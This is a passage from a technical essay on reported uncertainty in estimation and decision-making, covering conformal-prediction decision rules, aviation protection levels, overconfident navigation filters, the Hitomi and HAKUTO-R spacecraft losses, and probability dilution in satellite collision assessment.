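The method can't reach aviation's failure rates. For $\alpha$ of one in ten million, the position in step 2 is no higher than $n$ only if there are at least 9,999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the only interval the method can guarantee is infinite. Aviation engineers therefore have to make assumptions about the tails, while a hospital or a robot developer that accepts one miss in 20 or 50 doesn't need to.

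### Choosing an action from a set

The alert-limit rule is a *max-min* rule, which selects the action whose worst outcome within the bound is best. When the protection level is 21 m, regulators accept even the worst position inside the bound, so the pilot can continue. When it is 37 m, the worst position is unacceptable to them, so the pilot has to break off the approach.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, worked out when this rule is optimal. Their decision maker receives utility $u(a,y)$ from action $a$ when the truth is $y$, and wants a guaranteed minimum $\nu(X)$ for each case such that

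$$\Pr[u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The aim is to make this minimum as high as possible on average. If the decision maker knows only a prediction set with coverage $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha < 1/2$, the max-min rule is the best choice against the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage.

Their second, more surprising result is that this kind of decision maker would do no better knowing the whole distribution than applying the max-min rule to well-designed sets. To see why, take the best possible actions and their guaranteed minimums, and let each set contain every $y$ for which the action reaches its minimum. These sets contain the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because the minimums are guaranteed with that probability. Applying the max-min rule to them then gives a minimum at least as high as before.

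Kiyani and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays, with these utilities.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

For a patient with a 90% chance of being healthy and a 10% chance of COVID-19, the expected utility is 9 for doing nothing and 4.4 for ordering more tests. Someone who maximizes expected utility would send the patient home. But if the prediction set is "normal or COVID-19", the worst-case utility is 0 for doing nothing and 4 for more tests, so someone who follows the max-min rule would order the tests.

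In the experiment, a rule that maximized expected utility with a calibrated model took no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. The max-min rule, with sets designed for it and $\alpha$ at 2%, reduced this to below 10%, with average utility less than 5% lower. These results don't show that the probabilities were at fault, because the first rule had the highest average utility, as intended. If doctors find the first rule's mistakes unacceptable, the utility table probably understates the harm of sending a COVID-19 patient home.

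Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, found a weakness in the max-min rule. It ignores everything outside the set, however harmful. They therefore looked for the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the coverage allows. For a set $S$, that loss is

$$L_S(a) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha\,\big(\ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a)\big)_+,$$

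where $\ell_{\text{in}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set, and $(x)_+$ again means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise.

They also ran the X-ray experiment with a harsher loss table, in which doing nothing for a COVID-19 or pneumonia patient has a loss of 100. If the set contains only "normal", doing nothing has no loss inside the set and a loss of up to 100 outside it, so its $L_S$ is $100\alpha$. Ordering more tests has a loss of 6 for a healthy patient and at most 3 for anyone else, so its $L_S$ is 6. The new rule therefore chooses more tests whenever $\alpha$ is above 6%, while the max-min rule chooses doing nothing at any $\alpha$.

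With the original table, the two methods performed similarly. With the harsher table, the max-min method's average loss rose sharply as $\alpha$ increased, while the new method remained stable and made almost none of the worst mistakes. A rule that used calibrated probabilities still had a slightly lower average loss. Wang and Dobriban found a similar pattern in a simplified driving task, where the max-min rule fell behind once $\alpha$ reached about 3%.

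The formula also explains why aviation can use the simpler rule. At an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million, the possibility of an error outside the bound would change the decision only if the loss from such an error were about five million times the loss from breaking off an approach. At a risk of 5%, a ratio of 20 is enough.

### When the guarantee holds only on average

The misses can fall in the cases that matter most, as with the tracker that was overconfident only in rain. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays clearly show healthy patients, and each of the others has a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of showing COVID-19. The set "normal" then contains the truth for exactly 95% of patients. With the first utility table, it guarantees the highest possible utility, 10, so it is an optimal set by the criterion of Kiyani and colleagues. But every COVID-19 patient goes home, and lowering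 $\alpha$ to 2% would protect only 60% of them.

This follows from maximizing the average guarantee. The optimal design gives less coverage to cases where full coverage would lower the guaranteed utility most, and those cases are often ambiguous.

Kiyani and colleagues note that developers can require the stated coverage separately for groups that they name in advance, such as patients over 70 or images taken at night. Requiring it for each true condition would deal with the hospital example, but they leave that to future work. Nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual input from a finite sample without further assumptions. Wang and Dobriban derive their rule as if such a guarantee were possible, then show by experiment that the rule still helps when coverage holds only on average. ICAO's limit is stricter than what either paper requires because it applies to "any approach", so a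 safe approach on a clear day can't compensate for a dangerous one in a storm.

### When conditions change

A conformal guarantee also stops holding when new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. If the engineer calibrated the tracker's ±4 m interval in clear weather and fog doubles its errors, the interval stays at ±4 m but its coverage falls from 95% to about 67%, assuming Gaussian errors. A filter's covariance fails in the same way, but a recipient who has been promised a guarantee has less reason to expect the failure.

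EGNOS shows that maintaining a guarantee can require withdrawing the service. The current solar cycle has been stronger than forecasters predicted, and it disturbed the ionosphere, the charged layer of the atmosphere that delays satellite signals, in ways the system had not encountered before. The bound held because people monitored the conditions and suspended LPV-200 north of 60° latitude between November 2024 and February 2025. EGNOS did not fully restore the promised service until July.

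In less demanding operations, errors came closer to exceeding the bound. On 1 February 2025, the horizontal error at a station in Djerba, Tunisia, reached 89% of its protection level, though it was still far below the 556 m alert limit for that operation. The receiver had switched to GPS's own, simpler model of the ionosphere, as the rules allow when EGNOS corrections are missing. With EGNOS corrections alone, the error would have been 61% of the protection level.

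### What a bound leaves out

A single bound doesn't suit a recipient who weighs the harm of having too little against the harm of having too much. In the propellant example, where a shortfall was 99 times as bad as a surplus, the best load was 123 kg. A bound that fails once in ten million times would be 153 kg, and loading that much has about twice the expected loss of the best load.

To work back from the bound to a lower percentile, the operator would need to know the shape of the distribution. For the receiver with reflections, the bound at one in ten million is 14.3 m. Someone who assumed a Gaussian would divide by 5.33 and calculate a 95% interval of ±5.3 m, when ±2.2 m is enough.

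The sets in Kiyani and colleagues' theorem have a related limitation because each set depends on one recipient's utilities. A tracker that serves both an emergency brake and a route planner would need a different set for each. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one report could serve many cautious recipients, as a calibrated forecast does for recipients who maximize expected utility.

Even aviation regulators specify several points of the error distribution, not one bound. Besides the 35 m bound for LPV-200, ICAO allows the vertical error to exceed 10 m in fewer than one in 10 million approaches in normal conditions, and 15 m in fewer than one in 100,000 when part of the system has failed. These limits protect the last part of the descent, when the pilot is flying by sight and has to land from wherever the system has brought the aircraft. A designer who knew only the 35 m bound could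 not check whether a system met them.

### The price in lost availability

The drawback of a wide bound is that it can keep people from using the system when it is accurate enough. ICAO's minimum availability of 99% permits almost four days of lost service a year. Excluding an October signal failure unrelated to wide bounds, EGNOS met that minimum in 2025 in all but about 0.5% of its promised LPV-200 coverage area. Solar activity was strong that year, but the promised area is based on quieter periods because the availability maps leave out days with geomagnetic storms.

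Losing the service partway through an approach is a separate problem, because the pilot has to climb away and try again or use another aid. ICAO's limit works out to about one interruption in 12,500 approaches. The EGNOS commitment is weaker, at about one in 1,000 in the centre of its service area and one in 200 across most of the rest. ICAO lets countries use the system anyway if they take other precautions, such as not letting airlines plan a flight around satellite navigation alone. Regulators have relaxed the requirement for uninterrupted service but not the one for integrity.

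Whether the bound is worthwhile depends on how often the system refuses, how much harm a refusal does, and how often a dangerous error would occur without the bound. Suppose a receiver that never refused would be dangerously wrong in one approach in 100,000, and that a protection level prevents nearly all of these errors by refusing 1% of approaches. The bound is then worthwhile if one such error does more harm than 1,000 refusals. That is easily true for an airliner, but probably not for a delivery drone over an empty field, where a wrong position might mean losing one parcel.

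The consequences of a refusal depend on the alternatives. A pilot can climb away, use a ground-based landing system or divert to another airport. Satellite operators who treat a pass as safe only if the two spacecraft's error regions don't overlap must use fuel to manoeuvre whenever the regions overlap. A car at motorway speed can't report the distance ahead as unavailable and wait, because sudden braking is also risky. Its planner needs the probability of each distance to choose between two dangerous actions.

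Operators can measure the first two quantities from their records. The third is harder because dangerous errors are too rare to count directly. The choice between a 36 m and a 20 m bound therefore depends on evidence about the tails. The best test would be to check the narrower bounds against data that their designers did not use to fit them, including data from solar storms and from places where several signals reflect at once.

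## How often reported uncertainty is too small, and what that has cost

Years of measurements at known positions support an aircraft's protection level, but most other reported uncertainties have no such support. Software computes a covariance and passes it on, and the recipient can safely use it unadjusted only if someone has compared it with real errors. In several systems where researchers made this comparison, the covariance was far too small.

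### Four laser odometry filters on 67 routes

Rønning and colleagues tested four odometry filters, which estimate a vehicle's own movement from its sensors. All four use a laser scanner, and three also use an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. They ran the filters on recordings of 67 routes. Twelve were outdoor walks in Oxford, past buildings with plenty of distinct shapes for the scanner to detect. The other 55 came from a collection of deliberately difficult places with few or repetitive features. They then compared each estimated position with a reference, which for Oxford came from matching the scans to a surveyed map.

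In both collections and for all four filters, the reported 90% region did not contain the true position in any scan on a typical route.

| Filter | Typical error, Oxford | Variance too small by a factor of | Typical error, difficult routes | Variance too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-LIO | 23 cm | 570 | 0.8 m | 1,600 |
| Fast-LIO2 | 9 cm | 5,600 | 8 m | 2.2 million |
| Faster-LIO | 12 cm | 14,000 | 1.9 m | 280,000 |
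| I2EKF-LO | 2.4 m | 6.7 million | 31 m | 23 million |

Each factor is the number by which the reported variance would have to be multiplied for the median NEES to match that of an honest filter. A factor of 5,600 in variance is a factor of 75 in standard deviation.

On the difficult routes, each filter had average errors of 5 m or more on at least 21 of the 55 recordings. In the worst case, in a road tunnel, I2EKF-LO reported an accuracy of centimetres while its position was wrong by kilometres. Large errors are unsurprising in a smooth tunnel, because it looks the same to a scanner at every point along its length. But the reported uncertainty should have grown with the errors, and a vehicle relying on this filter could not have detected that it was lost.

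Rønning and colleagues checked several other explanations. Allowing for uncertainty in the reference positions between surveyed points lowered the NEES by at most 12%. On difficult routes where the filters did not get lost, the 90% regions still almost never contained the truth. The shape of the surroundings explained less than 2% of the scan-to-scan variation in the NEES. The filters were already far too confident after one update, whereas the gradual overconfidence that nonlinear filters can develop builds over hundreds of updates.

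They traced the fault to the update step, where the filters count thousands of laser points as independent measurements. The information a filter credits to a scan depends on the number of matched points, the directions of the surfaces they lie on and the noise setting. How well the scan fits the map affects the estimated position but not the covariance. A calculation from the settings and surface directions alone reproduced the reported precision to within about 1%.

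The researchers confirmed this by varying the noise setting and the number of points used, which made the filters report more or less precision on the same recordings. If the extra precision had been real, the errors would have shrunk along with the covariance and the NEES would have stayed level. In 22 of 23 cases, the NEES instead rose at the rate expected if the errors had not changed. In the remaining case, the error grew as the filter reported more precision.

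All four filters belong to one family, so the result doesn't show that every estimator is this overconfident. Another type of program, which re-estimates a whole window of recent scans together, understated its variance only 30-fold on the Oxford routes, but its 90% regions still contained the truth just 4% of the time. Some systems overstate their uncertainty, including the epidemic filter in the first section and many robot planners. The evidence on planners is thin because, as Serfling and colleagues point out, nobody had systematically compared calculated collision probabilities with actual collision rates while a robot moved and replanned.

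### A drone tracker with a fault that no noise setting could fix

A filter's covariance can be too small even when engineers have measured a sensor's errors and entered them. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, for example, simulates a drone tracker in which a mobile-phone base station picks up a phone's signals after they bounce off a drone, and a filter estimates the drone's horizontal position and velocity. One phone and a single row of antennas can't determine the drone's height, so the designers supply it as a fixed value.

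This filter's NEES (23.29 against an expected 4) showed overconfidence, while its NIS suggested too much caution. This is largely because the measured signal path from phone to drone to base station was about 8 m too short every time, with a random spread of only 2.3 m around that. The filter has no term for a constant error and instead assumes a random one of 8 m.

A simpler case shows why the two statistics differ. Suppose a sensor with the same errors measures the distance to a stationary object 16 times, and a filter averages the readings.

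| Assumed random error | Reported error after 16 readings | NEES (expected 1) | NIS (expected 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 m | 0.6 m | 195 | 1 |
| 8 m | 2 m | 16 | 0.08 |
| 32 m | 8 m | 1 | 0.005 |

The estimate and each new reading are wrong by the same 8 m, so this error cancels in the innovation, the difference between them, and only the smaller random part remains. The NEES compares the estimate with the truth, so it includes the full 8 m. An engineer who matches the noise setting to the innovations gets a perfect NIS but a filter that reports far too small an error. A setting of 32 m gives the right width after 16 readings, but after 64 readings the reported error falls to 4 m, which is again too small.

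The fixed height causes a similar problem. When the researchers set it to 15 m for a drone flying at 55 m, the typical error in one horizontal direction rose from 7.3 to 33.7 m, although the radio measurements were just as good. A filter's covariance doesn't include errors in anything the filter treats as known, such as the height here.

The researchers therefore added a second row of antennas and let the filter estimate height. In an idealized simulation without radio noise, the NEES fell to about 3.5, which they judged consistent. In the full simulation, the final height estimates from five flights were between 48.9 and 49.3 m when the drone was at 55 m. The filter had a new constant error of about 6 m, and because the flights agreed so closely, nobody could have noticed it without knowing the true height. With a second phone instead of the extra antennas, the average estimate was 55.3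 m.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest way to fix an overconfident filter is to increase its process noise $Q$, which makes its predictions less certain and gives new measurements more weight. In the earlier example of an object that moves away at 3 m per step, the filter's 95% interval contained the true position only 44% of the time. If the designer raises $Q$ from 2 to 12.8 m², the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the average lag falls from 3 to 0.75 m. The interval widens from ±2.8 to ±3.5 m and contains the true position 95% of the time. When the object isn't moving away, however, the filter now follows more of the measurement noise, so its typical error is 1.66 m instead of 1.41 m.

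Adding more process noise would not fix the laser filters, because an update never leaves the reported variance larger than the variance assigned to the measurement. If the filter is set to treat a scan as accurate to 0.7 mm, it will report an error of at most 0.7 mm after the update, however uncertain its prediction was.

Engineers can instead inflate the covariance, or the measurement noise the filter computes it from. On one Oxford route, Rønning and colleagues calculated that Fast-LIO2 would need to assume an error of 2 m per laser point to report a realistic covariance, about 100 times the scanner's actual ranging error. With 5,700 points per scan, the filter would then report an error of about 5 cm, which is close to its real error. But this setting works only for that number of points. With a quarter as many, the reported error would double, even though the calibration and map errors,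 which cause most of the real error, would not change.

When the cause is a nonlinear measurement, the filter can check each update after making it. The usual covariance formula assumes that the gain was the best possible. In their 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues replace it with a formula that is valid for any gain. In one dimension it is

$$P = (1-KH)^2P^- + K^2R,$$

where $H$ is the slope of the measurement, meaning how much the reading changes when the unknown quantity changes by one unit. The filter calculates $H$ at the predicted value to choose the gain, then again at the new estimate to find out what the update achieved.

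In one of their examples, the predicted value is 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a sensor accurate to 0.01 measures a curved function of the unknown. The slope at the predicted value is −1. The simplest standard filter uses that slope to reach an estimate of 1.54 and reports an error of 0.01. The true value is about −2.1, so the update has increased the actual error from 2.1 to 3.6 while reducing the reported error from 1.5 to 0.01. At the new estimate the slope is +0.98, and the formula then gives a standard deviation of 3.0. Because this is larger than the original 1.5, the filter discards the update and keeps its prediction.

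In simulations of five applications with four types of filter, this method often reduced errors by several orders of magnitude, with one extra calculation per measurement. The proof assumes that the approximation errors before and after the update are independent, which Jiang and colleagues admit is very hard to verify. The method also does little for filters that repeat each update until it settles, because their last approximation is already made at the new estimate. All four laser filters in the odometry study work this way.

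Covariance intersection addresses a different cause, which is counting the same information twice. Suppose two drones each report the distance of a ship with a variance of 1 m², and both estimates come from the same radar reading. Ordinary fusion treats them as independent and reports 0.5 m². If the drones keep exchanging and combining their estimates, the reported variance halves each time and falls to 0.001 m² after ten rounds, with no new measurement. Covariance intersection combines two estimates $A$ and $B$ with

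$$P^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1,$$

which leaves the variance at 1 m² however often the drones exchange the same estimate.

Covariance intersection gives wider intervals than necessary when the errors are independent. Suppose one sensor has an error variance of 1 m² from east to west and 9 m² from north to south, and another has the reverse. If their errors are independent, the best combination has a variance of 0.9 m² in each direction. Covariance intersection with equal weights produces the same estimate but reports a variance of 1.8 m². It also relies on input variances that aren't too small, so it could not have corrected the laser filters either.

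An engineer cannot choose among these repairs from the reported covariance alone. The choice depends on whether the problem comes from the motion model, a constant error, a nonlinear measurement or shared information, and finding that out usually takes reference data.

### Hitomi

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi in February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the loss began when a navigation filter rejected correct measurements.

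The satellite used two instruments to determine its attitude, the direction it pointed. Gyroscopes measured its rotation many times a second, but with a small constant error that added up over time. A star tracker measured the attitude directly, to within 8.8 arcseconds (about 0.002°). A Kalman filter combined their measurements and used the star tracker to estimate the gyroscopes' constant error.

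That morning, the satellite finished turning towards a new target at about 3:22 Japan time, and the Earth then blocked the star tracker's view until about 4:00. When the star tracker left standby at about 4:10, the filter restarted with a high gain, because the designers wanted observations to resume quickly. The high gain always made the estimated gyroscope error jump at first, but the estimate normally settled as more star readings arrived. This time the star tracker stopped supplying readings almost immediately, and the estimate stayed at 21.7° per hour. JAXA had no telemetry from those minutes and reconstructed what happened from later data and simulations.

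The onboard software therefore calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not. The star tracker was working again by about 4:14. At 21.7° per hour, the software's estimate would be off by 1.4° after four minutes, and the software rejected any star tracker reading more than 1° from its estimate. The designers had chosen this rule because star trackers occasionally give erratic readings and gyroscopes are accurate for a while without them. The limit was about 400 times the star tracker's stated error, yet the software rejected every reading from then on.

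The control system turned the satellite at about 22° per hour to counter the rotation it had calculated. The estimated attitude stayed on target while the real one drifted. By the last contact, shortly before 10:04, the side that should have been within 30° of the Sun was 123° away from it.

Hitomi also carried a sun sensor, but its accurate field of view was narrower than the satellite's normal range of attitudes. The designers worried that it would interrupt observations unnecessarily, so the software instead checked the Sun's direction using the estimated attitude, and that estimate was wrong. They also considered an automatic alarm for when the star tracker stopped updating the filter, but decided that ground staff could watch a count of missed updates in the telemetry. JAXA found that nobody had adequately communicated the procedure for doing so.

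When the wheels that controlled the satellite's attitude approached their limit, it switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. In an unrelated mistake four weeks earlier, a contractor's operator had entered thruster settings with the wrong sign, and nobody had tested them in a simulator. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until, according to JAXA's analysis, its solar panels and extended instrument boom broke off. With correct settings, the satellite should have turned its panels to the Sun and waited for commands.

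### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander on 26 April 2023. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the descent went as planned until the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and its measured altitude rose sharply. The software was not prepared for such a large difference from its own estimate, so it classified the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the altitude sensor from then on.

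When the lander's estimated altitude reached zero, it was still about 5 km up. It had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as it should just above the ground, and it kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel. Then it fell, and a fall from 5 km on the Moon ends at roughly 450 km/h.

ispace had included the rejection rule to protect the lander from a faulty altimeter. It changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The software could have allowed for the jump in altitude if its estimate had taken the cliff into account. ispace attributes the failure to the software and the scope of these simulations, and found that the lander's hardware performed well.

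### How rejection preserves an error

In both losses, a rule that should have kept bad measurements out kept a bad estimate in. It happens in a loop.

1. The estimate becomes wrong, because of a bad update or an event that the model doesn't include.
2. A correct measurement arrives and differs from the estimate by more than the gate allows.
3. The software discards it and carries the estimate forward with the model alone.
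4. The error stays or grows, so the next correct measurement also fails the test.

On Hitomi, the controller made the error grow by 22° every hour, so the evidence that the estimate was wrong became stronger while the software kept rejecting it. Without that rejection rule, a brief disturbance would have done little harm, because the next few star readings would have corrected the estimate.

Engineers had set the limits for both gates in advance, not from a reported covariance, so a more honest covariance would not have changed what either gate rejected. The losses are therefore more direct evidence for reporting failed assumptions than for reporting honest intervals. It would have been useful to report that the filter had rejected every recent reading from a sensor that otherwise seemed to work. Hitomi's telemetry did include a count of missed updates, which shows that such a report also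 needs a recipient who knows what to do with it.

A realistic uncertainty could have helped if the gate had used it. If Hitomi's filter had reported an uncertainty of 20° per hour in its estimate of the gyroscope error, the attitude would have been uncertain by 1.3° after four minutes without star readings. A reading 1.4° from the estimate would then have been within the normal range of error, and a gate based on the covariance would have accepted it.

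Such a gate also widens while it rejects readings, because each prediction without an update adds process noise, but how quickly it widens depends on the settings that produced the covariance. Suppose every reading is 10 m from the estimate in both the honest and overconfident filters from the first section. The honest filter accepts a reading after ten rejections. The overconfident filter, whose process noise is set too low, rejects more than 1,450 readings before accepting one. A gate with a preset limit doesn't widen, so it keeps rejecting readings unless the error happens to shrink.

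Designers can break the loop by resetting the filter after a certain number of rejections, but a reset based on a broken sensor would replace a good estimate with a bad one. Before resetting, the software can check whether the rejected readings agree with each other. After a working altimeter passes over a cliff, its readings should be several kilometres above the estimate and fall at about the predicted rate. A broken altimeter is less likely to produce that pattern. A second, independent sensor would be better evidence. In one example in JAXA's analysis, Hitomi's other star tracker could have corrected the estimate.

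The software can also flag estimates made without new measurements. The simulated drone tracker often lost its target because scattered direction readings fell outside the range it accepted. The researchers added a routine that publishes a predicted position once a second, labelled as a prediction, and stops after 8 seconds. This raised the share of the flight with a usable track from 54% to 88%.

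### Simulated control with and without honest uncertainty

Accident reports can't show how much of the harm came from the reported covariance, because several things went wrong at once. Simulations allow a closer comparison. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a vehicle following a winding path between two boundaries. The controller used the reported covariance to decide how close the vehicle could safely get to the boundaries. The position sensor read 10% too high on average, and its errors grew with the quantity it measured. One filter modeled these errors, while a standard filter assumed noise of a fixed size.

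The standard filter reported less than half as much total variance as the better model, although the vehicle's typical tracking error was ten times as large. The vehicle strayed and never recovered in about 14% of runs with the standard filter and in none with the better model. These results are weaker evidence about interval width than they appear, because the better model also included the average 10% error and could correct for it. The researchers also limited the simulation to one measurement every ten seconds in order to exaggerate the difference.

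In their simpler test, with motion along a line, the standard filter overestimated the position, so the controller stopped the vehicle at 4.64, well short of the boundary at 5. With the better model, the vehicle reached 4.96. It never crossed the boundary with either filter. An overconfident filter can therefore be safe by luck, if its error makes the controller more cautious.

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, tested what happens when a controller ignores an honest covariance. They simulated a drone and a car heading for a goal past an obstacle, each with a safety controller that could override its ordinary one. One version of the safety controller treated the estimated position as exact. Two others added a fixed margin based on either the typical or the largest uncertainty. The last used the current covariance and calculated how it could change during the manoeuvre.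 The table gives the share of 2,000 runs that ended in a collision, with all margins set at three standard deviations.

| Safety controller | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimate as exact | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Fixed margin, typical uncertainty | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Fixed margin, largest uncertainty | 0% | 0% |
| Uses the changing covariance | 0% | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from having any reasonable margin, which supports the case for a fixed bound. But the fixed margin was set for the largest uncertainty, so the safety controller intervened even near a beacon, where the car's sensor was most accurate. Using the current covariance instead mainly reduced steering correction, cutting the total by 36%.

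In a harder test, a vehicle had to escape a pursuer that always made the most dangerous move. With no safety controller, between 25 and 31% of runs ended in a collision. A controller that treated the estimate as exact lowered that rate by only about one percentage point. The fixed margins lowered it to between 4 and 11%, and the controller that used the changing covariance lowered it to between 0.1 and 2.5%. But that last controller intervened in more than 90% of runs, about three times as many as would have ended in a collision without it. Paudel and Borquez attribute the frequent interventions to very noisy sensors and to planning for the worst possible measurements.

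The safety guarantee assumes that the reported covariance is correct. In the drone test, three standard deviations gave a margin of about 46 cm. If the drone's filter had understated its variance by a factor of 5,600, as Fast-LIO2 did in Oxford, the margin would have been 6 mm, and the drone would have collided about as often as it did with the controller that treats the estimate as exact.

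## When more uncertainty makes a satellite collision look less likely

In satellite collision avoidance, the less an operator knows about the positions of two objects, the lower the calculated probability that they will collide, once the uncertainty passes a certain point. Engineers who distrust a covariance often enlarge it, which is cautious for most recipients but can make a collision look less likely here. The calculated probability can fall this way even when the covariance is honest, so an honest width may not be enough for a safe decision.

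### How operators calculate a collision probability

Operators call a predicted close approach between two orbiting objects a conjunction. Software projects both orbits forward to the moment when the objects will be closest, and gives a position and a covariance for each. As Morris, Hejduk and Newman explain in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, the encounter is usually so brief that one object's path relative to the other is nearly a straight line. Analysts can then work in the plane perpendicular to that line.

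1. They subtract one predicted position from the other, which gives the estimated miss distance $D$.
2. They add the two covariances to get the uncertainty of the relative position. In the simplest case it is the same in every direction, with a standard deviation $S$.
3. They treat both objects as spheres and add the radii to get a combined radius $R$. The objects collide if the true miss distance is less than $R$.
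4. They calculate how much of the Gaussian distribution lies inside a circle of radius $R$. That share is the collision probability, $P_c$.

If $S$ is much larger than $R$, the density is almost constant across the circle, so the probability is roughly the density times the circle's area:

$$P_c \approx \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2S^2}\right).$$

Suppose the combined radius is 10 m and the estimated miss distance is 500 m.

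| Position uncertainty $S$ | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 50 million |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 |
| 354 m | 1 in 6,800 |
| 1 km | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10 km | 1 in 2 million |

As $S$ grows, the exponential factor rises towards 1, because the true position is more likely to be far from the estimate. But the factor $R^2/2S^2$ shrinks, because the same probability spreads over a larger area and less of it falls inside the circle. The collision probability peaks when $S$ is $D/\sqrt{2}$, which is 354 m here. Researchers call the decline beyond this peak *probability dilution*. Most operators manoeuvre when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, so in this example they would act only if $S$ were between about 240 and 590 m.

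Routinely padding the covariance is therefore unsafe here. If $S$ is really 400 m, the probability is 1 in 7,000 and the operator should move the satellite. An engineer who doubled the reported error as a precaution would calculate a probability of 1 in 16,000 and cancel the manoeuvre.

Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare the two sides of the peak to cars in a large car park. Someone who knows that two cars are at opposite ends can be sure they aren't side by side. Someone who knows only that both are somewhere in the car park will also think they're unlikely to be side by side, but a little more information could show that they are.

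Dilution doesn't affect the automated car from the first section. If the tracker puts the van at 52 m and the car needs 50 m to stop, the probability that the van is too near is 16% with a standard deviation of 2 m and 46% with one of 20 m. The probability keeps rising toward 50% as the standard deviation grows, because every distance below 50 m is dangerous. A satellite, by contrast, is in danger only inside a small circle surrounded by safe space.

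### The ceiling on the probability

Even a predicted direct hit can have a low collision probability. When $D$ is zero, the calculation has an exact answer:

$$P_c = \int_0^R \frac{r}{S^2}\,e^{-r^2/2S^2}\,dr = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{R^2}{2S^2}\right).$$

No other estimated distance gives a higher collision probability, so the quality of the tracking sets a ceiling. When $S$ is ten times $R$, the ceiling is 0.5%, and an analyst will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the tracking stations measure. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) notes that ratios above ten are normal. Satellites are metres across, while position uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

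An operator can try to compensate by acting on small probabilities. To see how well this works, suppose two objects really are heading for a direct hit. The true miss distance is zero, so the estimated distance consists entirely of tracking error. For Gaussian errors, $\exp(-D^2/2S^2)$ is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the calculated probability equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the ceiling. The chance that it exceeds a threshold $T$ is therefore about

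$$1 - \frac{2TS^2}{R^2},$$

or zero if the ceiling is below $T$. When Balch and colleagues wrote, NASA's conjunction team treated probabilities above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. The table also shows the lower threshold that most operators use now.

| $S/R$ | Direct hits detected at 4.4 in 10,000 | Direct hits detected at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | 98% |
| 20 | 64.8% | 92% |
| 40 | none | 68% |
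| 80 | none | none |

Detection falls to zero when the ratio of uncertainty to combined radius reaches about 33.7 with the higher threshold and 70.7 with the lower one. For a combined radius of 5 m, the higher threshold can detect a collision course only when the uncertainty is below about 170 m. Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold detects collisions at a consistent rate, because the rate depends on the tracking quality of each conjunction. The rate also depends on the shape of the covariance, since real position errors are never equal in every direction.

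They accept that dilution would make sense if the spread came from random motion of the satellite itself. If a tumbling satellite on a collision course fired its thruster in a random direction, a stronger push would make a miss more likely. But recalculating an orbit with worse data doesn't change the satellite's path, so it doesn't make a miss more likely.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1. When the data are poor, an analyst has little reason to believe a collision will happen, and the rule turns this lack of evidence into a strong belief that it won't.

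Their *false confidence theorem* extends the point to any method that reports an ordinary probability density for a fixed unknown quantity. For any chosen confidence level and frequency, such as 99% and 95%, some false statement about the quantity receives at least 99% confidence in at least 95% of repetitions with new data. The proof takes four steps.

1. The reported density has a highest value, which can vary with the data. Find a number $\eta$ that this highest value stays at or below in at least 95% of repetitions.
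2. Draw a region around the true value with a volume of $\alpha/\eta$, where $\alpha$ is 1%.
3. The probability inside the region is at most the highest density times the volume. In at least 95% of repetitions, that is no more than $\eta \times \alpha/\eta = \alpha$.
4. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false, yet it receives all the remaining probability, which is at least 99%.

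A tracker with a standard deviation of 2 m, for example, never reports a density above 0.2 per metre, so it gives any 5 cm interval a probability of at most 1%. If the van is exactly 52 m away, the tracker will still assign a probability of at least 99% to the van not being within 2.5 cm of 52 m. This is harmless because no planner's decision depends on it. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that it is in a sense obvious that such statements exist, which is partly why most statisticians haven't taken the theorem very seriously. In a satellite conjunction, however, the small region around the true value may be the set of outcomes that count as a collision.

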